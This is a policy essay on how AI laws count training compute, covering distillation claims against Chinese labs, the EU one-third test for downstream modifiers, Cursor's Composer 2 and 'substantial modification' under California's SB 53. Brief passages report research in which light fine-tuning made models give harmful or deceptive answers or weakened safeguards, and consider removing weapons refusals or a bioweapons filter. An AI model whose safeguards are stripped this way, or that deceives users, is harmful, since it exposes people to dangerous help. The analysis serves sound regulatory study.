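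In July, a senior White House official said that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on large-scale distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies call distillation a legitimate and useful research technique, but they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using it maliciously. They say that these companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, and that distillation is the core of the companies' model development rather than a supplement to it.

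The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. They are essentially objecting that DeepSeek counted the student's training but not the teacher's work. Under the EU annex, running the teacher to generate private data would count towards the total, but training the teacher would not.

The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those two models came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after the first release of R1. The list cannot be right as written, though the agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models.

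China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that its spokesperson described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Both governments therefore accept that the technique is legitimate, but they disagree about whether these companies obtained the data improperly and how much it helped them.

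The second disagreement matters more for a compute threshold, and there is less public evidence on it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which analyses the April measures and favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how central distillation is to any one laboratory. The September advisory asserts that it is central, but its evidence is mainly the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further, finding in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models.

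The legal response has been slower than the accusations. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not put any of the companies on the Entity List for distillation. The list restricts exports to named foreign firms. Anthropic had meanwhile stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. A week later, Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, reported on a proposal for NIST, the federal standards agency, to develop guidance.

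These campaigns would add very little to a compute count. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they came to 32 billion tokens. A teacher using 400 billion weights per token would need about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP to process them, and a student with 100 billion weights would need another 1.9 × 10^22 to train on them. The total is less than half a percent of the EU threshold, even though these exchanges were the most valuable part of the companies' training data if the American agencies are right about what the companies gained.

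### Whether to count the teacher's training

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the House bill, calls distillation a loophole that lets China get around export controls on chips. The same argument applies to compute thresholds, since distillation lets a developer benefit from computing that it didn't do or fully pay for. The obvious remedy is to add the teacher's training compute to the student's total, or to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos suggest.

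Either rule would cover many weak models. Training a student with one billion weights on 2 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $8,400 at Heim and Koessler's price. If training its teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the student would count as a model with systemic risk in the EU, as would every other student of that teacher. The capacity gap suggests that such a small model could not learn most of what its teacher learned.

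Web text is even harder to deal with. When a chatbot wrote a page, nobody can tell which model it was, how large it was or what it had learned from. A rule that counted every teacher's computation would require developers to trace the origins of trillions of tokens. For text that a developer merely finds, excluding the teacher's computation is the only workable rule, and the Commission was right to adopt it.

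These objections do not apply to a developer that trains its own teacher, because the developer knows how much compute the teacher used and which data it generated. If the developer never releases the teacher, that model may also be unregulated, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The developer could then sell a student with a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and have no systemic-risk duties for either model, unless the Commission designated the student.

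Training a teacher solely to exploit this gap would be a poor use of compute. For large students and total compute above 10^25 FLOP, Busbridge and colleagues estimate that the best plan divides the compute about equally among training the student, running the teacher and training the teacher. The EU rule would not count the last third. But the company would have got a better model of the same size by using all the compute to train it directly. The gap is more useful to a company that has already built a large model for internal work and can use it to teach smaller ones with little extra compute.

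The Commission could close most of this gap without counting every teacher. It could include the teacher's training when the student's provider or an affiliate trained the teacher and has not placed it on the market. It could also limit the exemption for public synthetic data to data the provider did not generate or commission. Both changes rely on facts the provider already has. They would still cover some weak students of unreleased teachers, but their providers could use the existing procedure to show that these models are not among the most advanced.

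Neither change would affect a company that uses a rival's model to teach its own. The company uses little compute itself, running the teacher adds little, and it cannot find out how much compute the rival used for training. The House bill would allow sanctions on such a company if it is foreign and its querying counts as an extraction attack, but would not require anyone to test the student model. In the EU, the Commission would have to designate the student model based on its abilities or number of users.

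## How much added training by another party makes a new model?

A company that can download a strong model's weights can train them further instead of imitating the model. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models". But the Act does not settle who has to comply afterwards, as *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, points out. Some modifications take a few hours on one chip, and others cost more than the original training. A rule has to avoid burdening thousands of hobbyists while still covering companies that have more or less built their own model. The Commission separates the two groups by a ratio of compute, but there is little evidence for the ratio it chose.

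### The one-third test

In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission counts a downstream modifier, meaning a party that is neither the original developer nor acting for it, as a provider only when its changes cause a "significant change" in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission took the idea from EU product law, under which an important overhaul of a product's performance, purpose or type can make it a new product. *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, notes that the guidelines seem to avoid calling the result a "new model", although the modifier takes on duties for it.

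The indicator of a significant change is that the modifier used more than a third of the original model's training compute. With M for the compute added and C for the original compute:

M > C / 3

The Commission chose a ratio instead of a fixed amount because the same modification costs more on a larger model. If the original developer used D tokens and the modifier adds d more, the number of weights, P, cancels out of the usual formula:

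M / C = (6 × P × d) / (6 × P × D) = d / D

Ordinary further training therefore crosses the threshold when the modifier uses more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, whatever the model's size. A fixed threshold, such as the 3 × 10^25 operations in California's SB 1047, amounts to a small addition to a very large model but a complete retraining of a smaller one.

The one-third threshold is high. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the modifier has to use more than 5 trillion to cross it, about five times as many as the Indian-language team used in its main phase of continued pre-training. A modifier training an adapter could use half as many tokens as the original developer before crossing the threshold, because adapter training doesn't compute corrections to the frozen weights and so takes roughly 4 × P operations per token instead of 6 × P.

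The Commission gives three reasons why changes of this size justify new duties. The original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much extra training will change the systemic risk. The modifier will probably have used enough data to raise copyright questions. Regulators and companies building on the model may need to know what has changed. These reasons don't explain why the threshold is a third rather than a fifth or a half, and the guidelines cite no experiment to support it. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may meet the criterion at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

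The test has not changed since. The European Commission repeats the ratio and the remark about few modifications in its questions and answers from April 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but none of the changes listed in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) affects this test. The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

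It is less clear how strictly the ratio applies. The guidelines call it "indicative", so the real test is whether the model has changed significantly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is firmer about the number, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, gives an example of a modifier that becomes a provider after both exceeding that ratio and materially changing the model.

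A company that spends 1% of the original compute on removing a model's refusals to help with weapons could be a provider under the guidelines, because the systemic risk has changed, but it is not one under the FAQ. If another company adds 40% and the model hardly changes, that company is a provider under the FAQ, but the CMS example suggests that it is not. The guidelines ought to prevail because they are the fuller text and the one the Commission formally approved, though a company that had relied on the FAQ would have a fair complaint.

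### When the original figure is unknown

Many developers do not publish their training compute. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace the ratio with a fixed amount. For a base model with systemic risk, the amount is a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Compute of the base model | Line if the modifier knows it | Fallback line | Difference |
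|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^26, systemic risk | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 30 times lower |
| 2 × 10^25, systemic risk | 6.7 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2 times lower |
| 9 × 10^24, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 | 90 times lower |

At Heim and Koessler's price for compute, a modifier of the largest model could spend about $70 million before crossing the known line but only $2.3 million before crossing the fallback. For the smallest model in the table, the amounts are $2.1 million and $23,000. The fallback also lacks the main advantage of a ratio. Someone who adds 1.2% to the largest model's training compute becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, although few people would call so small an addition a retraining.

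The fallback in effect treats the base model as only just above the threshold for its class. This is cautious, and it gives modifiers a good reason to find out the real figure. But the original provider holds that figure and has no matching reason to share it. A provider that doesn't want rivals to build on its model can make doing so more expensive by withholding the figure.

A modifier who has downloaded the weights can at least count them, and then needs only the number of training tokens. The annex allows a 30% margin of error, so a modifier with good reason to think that the developer used between 20 and 30 trillion tokens can estimate 25 trillion and be well inside the margin. If it knows only that the number was between 10 and 40 trillion, no single estimate is good enough, and under a literal reading it must use the fallback. This is strange, because even the lowest number in the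 range may give a much higher threshold than the fallback does. Letting the modifier use the lowest plausible figure for the base model would be more sensible, but the guidelines do not provide for this.

Customers who fine-tune a model through its developer's online service have even less information, since they never see the weights. The Commission would decide case by case whether the customer or the developer had made the modification, and control of the weights may be an important factor. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), compliance professionals who advise businesses on such cases, report in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* that modifiers may struggle to estimate the compute reliably without information from the original provider.

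### Several modifiers in a row

Companies often build on models that someone else has already modified, and the guidelines have no rule for this. Suppose the original developer trains a model using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Three unconnected companies then modify it in turn, each adding 30% to the total compute used to make the version it received.

| Modifier | Compute added | One third of the version received | Running total |
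|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.8 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 | 7.8 × 10^24 |
| Second | 2.34 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |
| Third | 3.04 × 10^24 | 3.38 × 10^24 | 1.32 × 10^25 |

The final model has 2.2 times the compute of the original and is above the threshold for systemic risk, yet none of the three companies added enough compute to become the provider. A single company that did all this training would have added 120% of the original compute and become the provider.

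This assumes that "the original model" means the version each company started from. It could also mean the model at the beginning of the chain, since the first company never became the provider of a new model. The threshold would then stay at 2.0 × 10^24, and the second and third companies would both exceed it. But if they each added only 1.8 × 10^24, as the first company did, they would stay below the threshold and the total would still reach 1.14 × 10^25, or 1.9 times the original.

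Adding up all the modifications since the first release would close the gap. But a company's status would then depend on work by strangers, who may have published the weights without saying how long they trained them.

### A rival line at 15%

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower figure, 15%, though they were answering the slightly different question of when fine-tuning should count towards the threshold of 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. They did not want to count all fine-tuning, because it is very common and most of it takes little compute. At the end of 2024, the model library Hugging Face held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. To distinguish ordinary fine-tuning from disguised retraining, they looked for the smallest addition that reliably makes a model better. They would count several small additions together.

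They derive the figure from the Chinchilla study of 2022, which measured how loss falls as compute rises:

- The standard deviation of the loss in that study is about 1%, so a fall of about 2% is needed for 95% confidence that a model has really improved.
- Loss falls in proportion to C^−0.15.
- If x is the factor by which compute has to grow, then x^−0.15 = 0.98, and x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144.

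That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15% to avoid false positives.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the exponent. With the exponent of 0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues found, the same calculation gives 0.98^(−1/0.050) = 1.50. A modifier would then have to add 50%, which is more than the EU's threshold of one third.

Applying 0.15 to the whole loss is also a problem. In the Chinchilla formula, 1.69 + 406/P^0.34 + 411/D^0.28, an exponent of about 0.15 describes only the last two terms, and only when compute is split well between weights and data. No amount of training reduces the 1.69. For Chinchilla itself, which had 70 billion weights (P) and 1.4 trillion training tokens (D), the formula gives a loss of 1.94, of which more training could remove at most 0.25. Cutting the whole loss by 2% would take about three times the compute.

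Fine-tuning is even less efficient than this suggests, at least as measured by general loss. Scaling laws compare models trained from scratch, where a developer with a larger budget can use more weights as well as more data. A modifier normally keeps the same number of weights and can only add data. In the Chinchilla formula, this changes only the data term, and training on 15% more text of the same kind would lower the loss by about 0.3%.

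Loss on general text is a poor measure of fine-tuning, although both 15% and a third would be too low by that measure. Modifiers choose data that differs from the original data because they want the model to get better at something in particular. For example, a model can get much better at mathematics while its predictions of ordinary web text stay the same or get slightly worse.

Loss does seem informative when a developer measures it on the right kind of text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI code editor company Cursor, describes a small experiment in which the team continued the pre-training of a 30-billion-weight Qwen coding model with three different amounts of compute. Each version then had the same short fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Lower loss on Cursor's own code after the fine-tuning predicted higher scores in the reinforcement learning. The experiment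 covered only three versions of one model in one field, so it supports a link between lower loss and higher scores but doesn't establish what percentage of added compute is significant.

The 15% line does not follow from Chinchilla, but it may still be a reasonable policy. Nearly all fine-tuning falls well below it, and it would catch some serious retraining that the EU's test misses. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that it would affect only large organisations, because 15% of a training run of 10^26 operations costs over $15 million by their estimate. That is true only for models near the American threshold. If the EU used 15% to decide who becomes a provider, a company modifying a model of 10^24 FLOP would cross the line after spending about $105,000 at Heim and Koessler's price.

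### What a small amount of training can change

There is plenty of evidence that small additions of compute can make large differences to a model's abilities in a particular field, contrary to the assumption behind any ratio of this kind. Pistillo and Villalobos plot test scores for three families of fine-tuned models, Bloomz, Flan and Minerva (which was fine-tuned on mathematics), against those of their base models. Fine-tuning always used less than 10% of the training compute, yet it markedly affected scores, particularly on narrow tasks. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a 2023 Apollo Research paper describing a method that drastically improved a model's performance on a range of tasks for between 0.1% and 1% of the pre-training cost.

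Reinforcement learning has since produced gains from very little data. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion weights on MATH12K, a set of mathematics problems, and then on harder questions made by combining those problems. The second stage raised the model's score by 9.7 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest and by 5.2 points on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects besides mathematics. A third stage, with questions that combined more problems, added another 2 points on average. Training on little data can still require a lot of compute, because in reinforcement learning a model may attempt each problem many times.

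Changing a model's behaviour can take even less training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of a narrow programming task. The resulting model gave harmful or deceptive answers about a fifth of the time to selected questions unrelated to programming. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, the training data would total 6 million tokens. The EU's threshold for a base model trained on 15 trillion tokens would be about 800,000 times higher. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) found that ordinary training data, used without harmful intent, could also weaken a model's safeguards, though less than data chosen for that purpose.

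The evidence on the other side comes mostly from studies of models' internal workings, two of which Pistillo and Villalobos cite. One used artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying capabilities and usually adds a thin layer on top of them. The other examined how models keep track of objects in a story and found that fine-tuning strengthened the mechanism the model already had. Both studies predate the large reinforcement learning runs of 2025 and 2026.

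A similar argument, made in a growing body of work that Cursor summarises, is that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to pick solutions it could already find. One way to check is to give the model several attempts at each task and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If training only improves the model's choices, its average score should rise while this best-of-several score stays flat. In Cursor's own training both scores rose, which suggests that the model learned to solve some tasks it could not solve before. But this was a very large training run, so the result is weak evidence about small ones.

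These findings conflict less than they appear to, because light fine-tuning can bring out an ability that a model already has but rarely uses, or that its safeguards suppress. A user would then notice a great difference even though researchers would find almost no new mechanisms in the model. The EU's test covers a significant change in systemic risk as well as in capabilities, so what the model will now do matters even if the ability isn't new, and compute is a particularly bad guide to that. Endal and colleagues raise the same concern, and advise businesses to assess the risks of any change they make to a model, however little compute it took.

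There is still a decent argument for leaving modifications that involve little added training outside the test. Almost anyone can make them, so a regulator could not supervise everyone who does. The Commission argues that heavy modifiers should be responsible because the original provider could not have foreseen the result. By the same reasoning, the original provider should plan before release for light fine-tuning, which it can foresee. I put more weight on this argument than on any claim that small changes are harmless, which the experiments contradict.

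### A heavy modification: Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2, a model for writing software, on 19 March 2026. It built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, but did not mention this in the launch post. Cursor co-founder Aman Sanger later called the omission "a miss", according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Moonshot's Kimi account confirmed the base model in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, which mentions Cursor's continued pre-training and "high-compute" reinforcement learning. Cursor's technical report also names the base model and describes both stages.

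In a post on 20 March, quoted by Dataconomy, Cursor employee Lee Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, and the rest came from Cursor's training. The report's main text does not give this split. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) paraphrases the figure as a quarter of the pre-training, but Robinson was referring to the compute spent on the final model.

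If the base model accounts for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor added three times the original compute, or nine times the EU's threshold. Robinson's estimate could be far off without changing the result, because a modifier crosses the threshold whenever the base model accounts for less than three-quarters of the total.

A more serious uncertainty is which compute Robinson included. For models without systemic risk, the annex counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the weights. It is debatable whether that covers the compute used to generate a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating them took up 87% of a typical training step for the larger CantoneseLLM model. If all of Cursor's compute went on reinforcement learning and 87% of it did not count, the remaining 13% would be 0.39 times the original compute, still just above a third. The true figure is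 probably higher, because Cursor also did continued pre-training on a large body of code, and all of that compute counts.

The test scores support the same conclusion. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Cursor measured 65.1 for Kimi K2.5 but Moonshot reported 73.0, so the improvement is either 8.6 points or 0.7, depending on which figure is right. Even so, the overall change in capabilities looks significant, and Cursor would be the provider of the modified model if it placed that model on the EU market.

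Cursor would find it difficult to argue that Composer 2 is too specialised to be a general-purpose model. The guidelines exclude models that can competently perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. But they treat code as a form of text, and Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web.

The added training could also have moved the model into the class with systemic risk. Kimi K2.5, the base model, uses 32 billion weights per token. If Moonshot trained it on D tokens, that training took about 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × D FLOP, and the total for Composer 2 is four times that. The total passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP if D is more than about 13 trillion, while the base alone would need about 52 trillion tokens to pass it. Developers of much smaller models in the Commission's annex used 18 and 36 trillion tokens, so it is quite possible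 that only Composer 2 is above the threshold. Cursor would then have to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, even though the base model was not in that class. Composer 2 would pass the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if D were more than about 130 trillion.

All this depends on one sentence from one employee, but the Commission can ask for better evidence. Its AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

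In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi K2.5 weights. The newsletter Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) puts Cursor's share of the total compute at 85%. If that is right, Cursor used 5.7 times the compute of the base model, which is 17 times the EU's threshold. Robinson has said that Cursor will do its own full pre-training in future. Cursor would then be the original provider, and there would be no base model to compare its compute with.

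## What counts as a substantial modification by the original developer?

The EU's one-third test applies only to those who modify another developer's model. A company that keeps training its own model is already the provider, so the test doesn't apply however much compute it adds. The company might change its model every few weeks by replacing the weights behind an existing name, giving a lightly tuned copy a new name, or altering the tools and safeguards around unchanged weights. In California, the developer has to decide whether each change is large enough to report, while the EU treats the whole series as one model with continuing duties.

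### California's undefined phrase

Under section 22757.12(c) of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces, a frontier developer has to publish a transparency report when it deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report is due before or at the same time as the release, and it can be part of a system card, the document that many developers already publish with a model. Every frontier developer has to give seven basic facts:

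- its website
- a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions on its use

Large frontier developers (those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue) must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and the role of outside evaluators.

The statute doesn't define "new" or "substantially modified", but it requires each large developer's safety framework to describe how the company decides when a model has changed enough to require a report. The developer must comply with its framework, so its own criterion binds it. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a precise criterion is easier to violate than a vague one. A company can rewrite its criterion if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

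A frontier developer with less revenue must still report but doesn't need a framework. A laboratory with no sales could therefore release a substantially modified model even though no one, including the laboratory, has defined "substantially modified."

The reporting test is separate from the "material modifications" that count towards 10^26 operations. A small fine-tuning run adds to the training total but may not require a report. Removing a safeguard might require one even if it adds no operations. The reporting duty doesn't cover internal use, because "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, except when the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Large developers instead send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

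An official definition could come first from New York, whose regulator can make rules.

### The criteria developers have published

The clearest test is in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company carries out a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. A later version counts as substantially modified, and needs another full assessment, if it meets both of these conditions:

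- It has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance".
- Google believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

To check the first condition, Google examines versions of the model after each round of later training. It looks at the model's origin, size, kinds of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It may also run short versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, not with the most recent release.

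The choice of baseline matters because a developer that always compares each version with the previous one might never find a substantial modification, even after the model has changed completely. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and then releases five updates, each adding 2 × 10^25. The fifth update adds only 7% to the total compute used for the fourth, and may improve the model by a similarly modest amount. But the fifth version has had 50% more training compute than the original.

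Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* uses a similar baseline, but with compute as one of the triggers. Meta plans to publish a report when it releases a model trained from scratch, and also when an update to an existing model does any of the following:

- takes substantially more computing than the total behind the last version with a published report
- crosses one of the company's risk thresholds
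- materially increases the model's abilities in a risk area, for example by adding tools, software for running it as an agent, or a new kind of input or output

Meta gives no percentage for a substantial increase in computing, and it qualifies the whole list with "as appropriate". Compute is also a questionable measure when a company's methods are improving quickly. When Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026, it reported matching the abilities of its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the compute, according to Fortune (2026). An update that uses little compute might therefore bring a large gain in abilities, so Meta has to rely mainly on the trigger for increased abilities to identify substantial modifications.

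OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's safety framework under California's SB 53, but it contains no test for substantial modification. Its most detailed rules on updating a report apply only to models subject to the EU AI Act. For other models, the nearest equivalent is a statement that OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model or thinks the risks have materially changed, partly to find out whether the report needs an update. The framework doesn't explain what evaluation results would lead to a new report, although SB 53 requires that explanation.

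xAI has the same gap. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published two days before SB 53 took effect, offered to share benchmark results "upon new major releases" without explaining what made a release major. The replacement, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), is more specific. It sets a full risk assessment at least once a year and lists events that may prompt a smaller one, including an updated model, a serious incident, and a new use or integration that materially increases risk. But xAI says only that it "may" act on these events, and it never connects them to the words "substantially modified".

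Anthropic outlined its framework for SB 53 on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its announcement describes the framework's risk categories and capability tiers, but not its criterion for updates. Anthropic also repeats its proposal for a federal law, under which developers would update their system cards "if models are substantially modified". A federal law with that wording would have the same gap as California's unless Congress defined the phrase.

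Google, OpenAI and xAI all say in some form that a company should reassess a model when its reasons for accepting the model's risks may no longer hold. The same idea appears in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for meeting the AI Act's duties. OpenAI and xAI cite the Code in their frameworks. The evaluation group METR had encouraged this kind of overlap with its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on California's SB 53. The Code's wording has therefore supplied much of what California's legislators left out.

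### Who would notice a missing report

In SB 53's first eleven months, there appears to have been no public enforcement case over whether an update needed a report. This is only weak evidence that developers have reported everything they should. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a briefing by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's Attorney General.

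*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, is more favourable to SB 53, which it describes as trusting companies to design their own risk practices while empowering government bodies to check their claims. For updates, ARI's account fits the statute better, because a developer that decides a change is too small to report doesn't have to tell the state about the change or explain its decision. The state can compare a published report with a published framework, but it can't make that comparison if the developer doesn't publish a report.

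Under Google's criterion, an investigator can at least ask about the results of the comparison with the last assessed version. But the criterion's second condition depends on what Google believes. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the framework as a whole for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

### One model for life in the EU

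Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Any later work on the model by the provider or on its behalf, whether before or after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle.

A version's name therefore doesn't affect the provider's duties. A provider can't avoid them by releasing a much stronger version under an old name or by dividing a large update into small ones, and renaming a minor update doesn't create a second set of duties. The duty to assess and reduce systemic risk also continues between releases, so it applies when a provider weakens a safeguard as well as when it does new training.

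xAI's December 2025 document shows how little names can reveal. It includes a disclosure giving approximate dates on which eight versions of the company's Grok model began training. Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast all have the same date, September 2024, while Grok 4.1 began in May 2025. If the four versions with the same date came from one pre-training run, they are one model under the guidelines, even though one of them has a new whole number in its name. Grok 4.1 could be a separate model, despite a name that suggests a small revision. The dates alone can't settle this, because xAI doesn't say which versions share a run, but the Commission could ask.

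The European approach still needs a test for when to update the report. Under its framework, OpenAI will update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined", for instance because further training changed the model's abilities or a new integration increased the risk. This judgement is much like the one California leaves to developers. The EU has moved the judgement from whether there is a new model to whether an existing report is still adequate.

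OpenAI also promises to decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update, a regular review that SB 53 doesn't require. OpenAI won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if the company plans to release a more capable model within a month. The last exception fits awkwardly with the lifecycle rule, which treats a more capable release from the same pre-training run as the same model. In that case, it makes little sense to postpone the report because a different model is coming. A company that releases improved versions every few weeks could use the exception repeatedly, though each release might require an updated report.

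### The small model taught by the large one

The lifecycle rule works least well when a provider uses one of its models to make another. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small model from random weights. The small model takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including the compute used to generate private data. It might be a later development of the large model, since the same provider made it afterwards and much of its ability comes from the large model. Or it might be a new model with its own lifecycle.

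If the modified model counts as the same model, it is classed as having systemic risk, and the provider has to cover it in its existing assessment. If it counts as a new model, its total training compute is below 10^25 floating-point operations, so it falls outside that class unless the Commission designates it. Treating it as a new model would save the provider a good deal of work.

I think the second answer is also the better reading. The small model has its own weights and its own training run, and the annex's exemption for the compute that trained a "parent" model would be pointless if parent and student were one model. But the guidelines don't specify how large a "large pre-training run" must be, so a student with only a short training run may have no clear beginning to its lifecycle. The case for treating it as part of the parent is stronger if it starts from some of the parent's weights.

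California's law has a similar gap. The developer could release a student model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without a transparency report, even if it had tested only the teacher model.

### The same words in other laws

California defines substantial modification in another law, AB 2013, which since January 2026 has required developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. The term covers any new version, release or other update that "materially changes" a system's functionality or performance. The definition expressly includes the results of retraining and fine-tuning. Developers must publish the training data information before making a substantially modified system available to Californians.

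A court could borrow AB 2013's definition for SB 53, since the two laws come from the same legislature and took effect on the same day. But AB 2013 covers systems and services, and is meant to reveal what data went into them. When legislators wrote SB 53 a year later, they let large developers write their own definition instead of copying this one. A new catastrophic risk assessment under SB 53 also takes far more work than updating an AB 2013 disclosure. xAI's disclosure gives one general description of its data for nearly all the Grok versions it lists, so adding another version might take a single line.

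Article 3(23) of the EU AI Act defines "substantial modification" for AI systems, not models. It covers a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance with those requirements. A change to the system's intended purpose also counts. A high-risk system that has been substantially modified needs a new conformity assessment. For example, a company that sells software for screening job applicants may substantially modify it by replacing the language model inside it with a newer version, even though both versions count as the same model under the guidelines.

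The reference to planned changes would be useful in a frontier law. A developer could test a model with the tools it expects to add over the next six months, and report again only if its changes went beyond that plan. Google already does something similar when it tests models with the kinds of software people are likely to build around them.

Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state has since replaced, defined an "intentional and substantial modification" as a deliberate change to an AI system that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. A similar definition based on catastrophic risk would suit SB 53 better than a test based on performance, because it would cover a model that had become more dangerous without becoming more capable. But the developer would have to judge the risk before knowing whether it had to report on it.

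### Same weights, new tools, no filter

Suppose a large developer releases a chatbot model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Its transparency report describes a filter, a separate program that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Four months later, the company gives the model tools for running code and searching scientific databases, and it switches off the filter because customers complained that it blocked research questions. The model's weights and training total have not changed.

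In California, the company could argue that a model is what training produces, and that the model has not changed. But SB 53 treats a model as a kind of system, which could include tools and filters. In practice, the answer would probably depend on the company's own framework. The table applies the published criteria to each change separately.

| Framework | Adding the tools | Removing the filter |
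|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Substantial only if the tools bring meaningful new abilities that undermine the last assessment | Not substantial by itself, because the model's abilities are the same |
| Meta | New report if the tools materially increase abilities in a risk area | Updated report if the change materially alters the earlier risk assessment |
| OpenAI | No test for California; updated EU report if the integration undermines the basis for accepting the risk | No test for California; updated EU report on the same condition |
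| xAI | May prompt a smaller evaluation | May prompt a smaller evaluation |

Under Google's framework, the filter matters if the model has already reached one of the company's levels for dangerous abilities. Google would then have to be satisfied that the remaining safeguards still kept the risk acceptable, so it might have to reconsider the deployment even if it had no substantially modified model to report on.

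If the company's framework commits it to using such a filter, switching the filter off without changing the framework could violate SB 53, whether or not a report is due. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. Leaving the old report online, with its description of the filter, might break that rule, though the company could reply that the description was true when it published the report.

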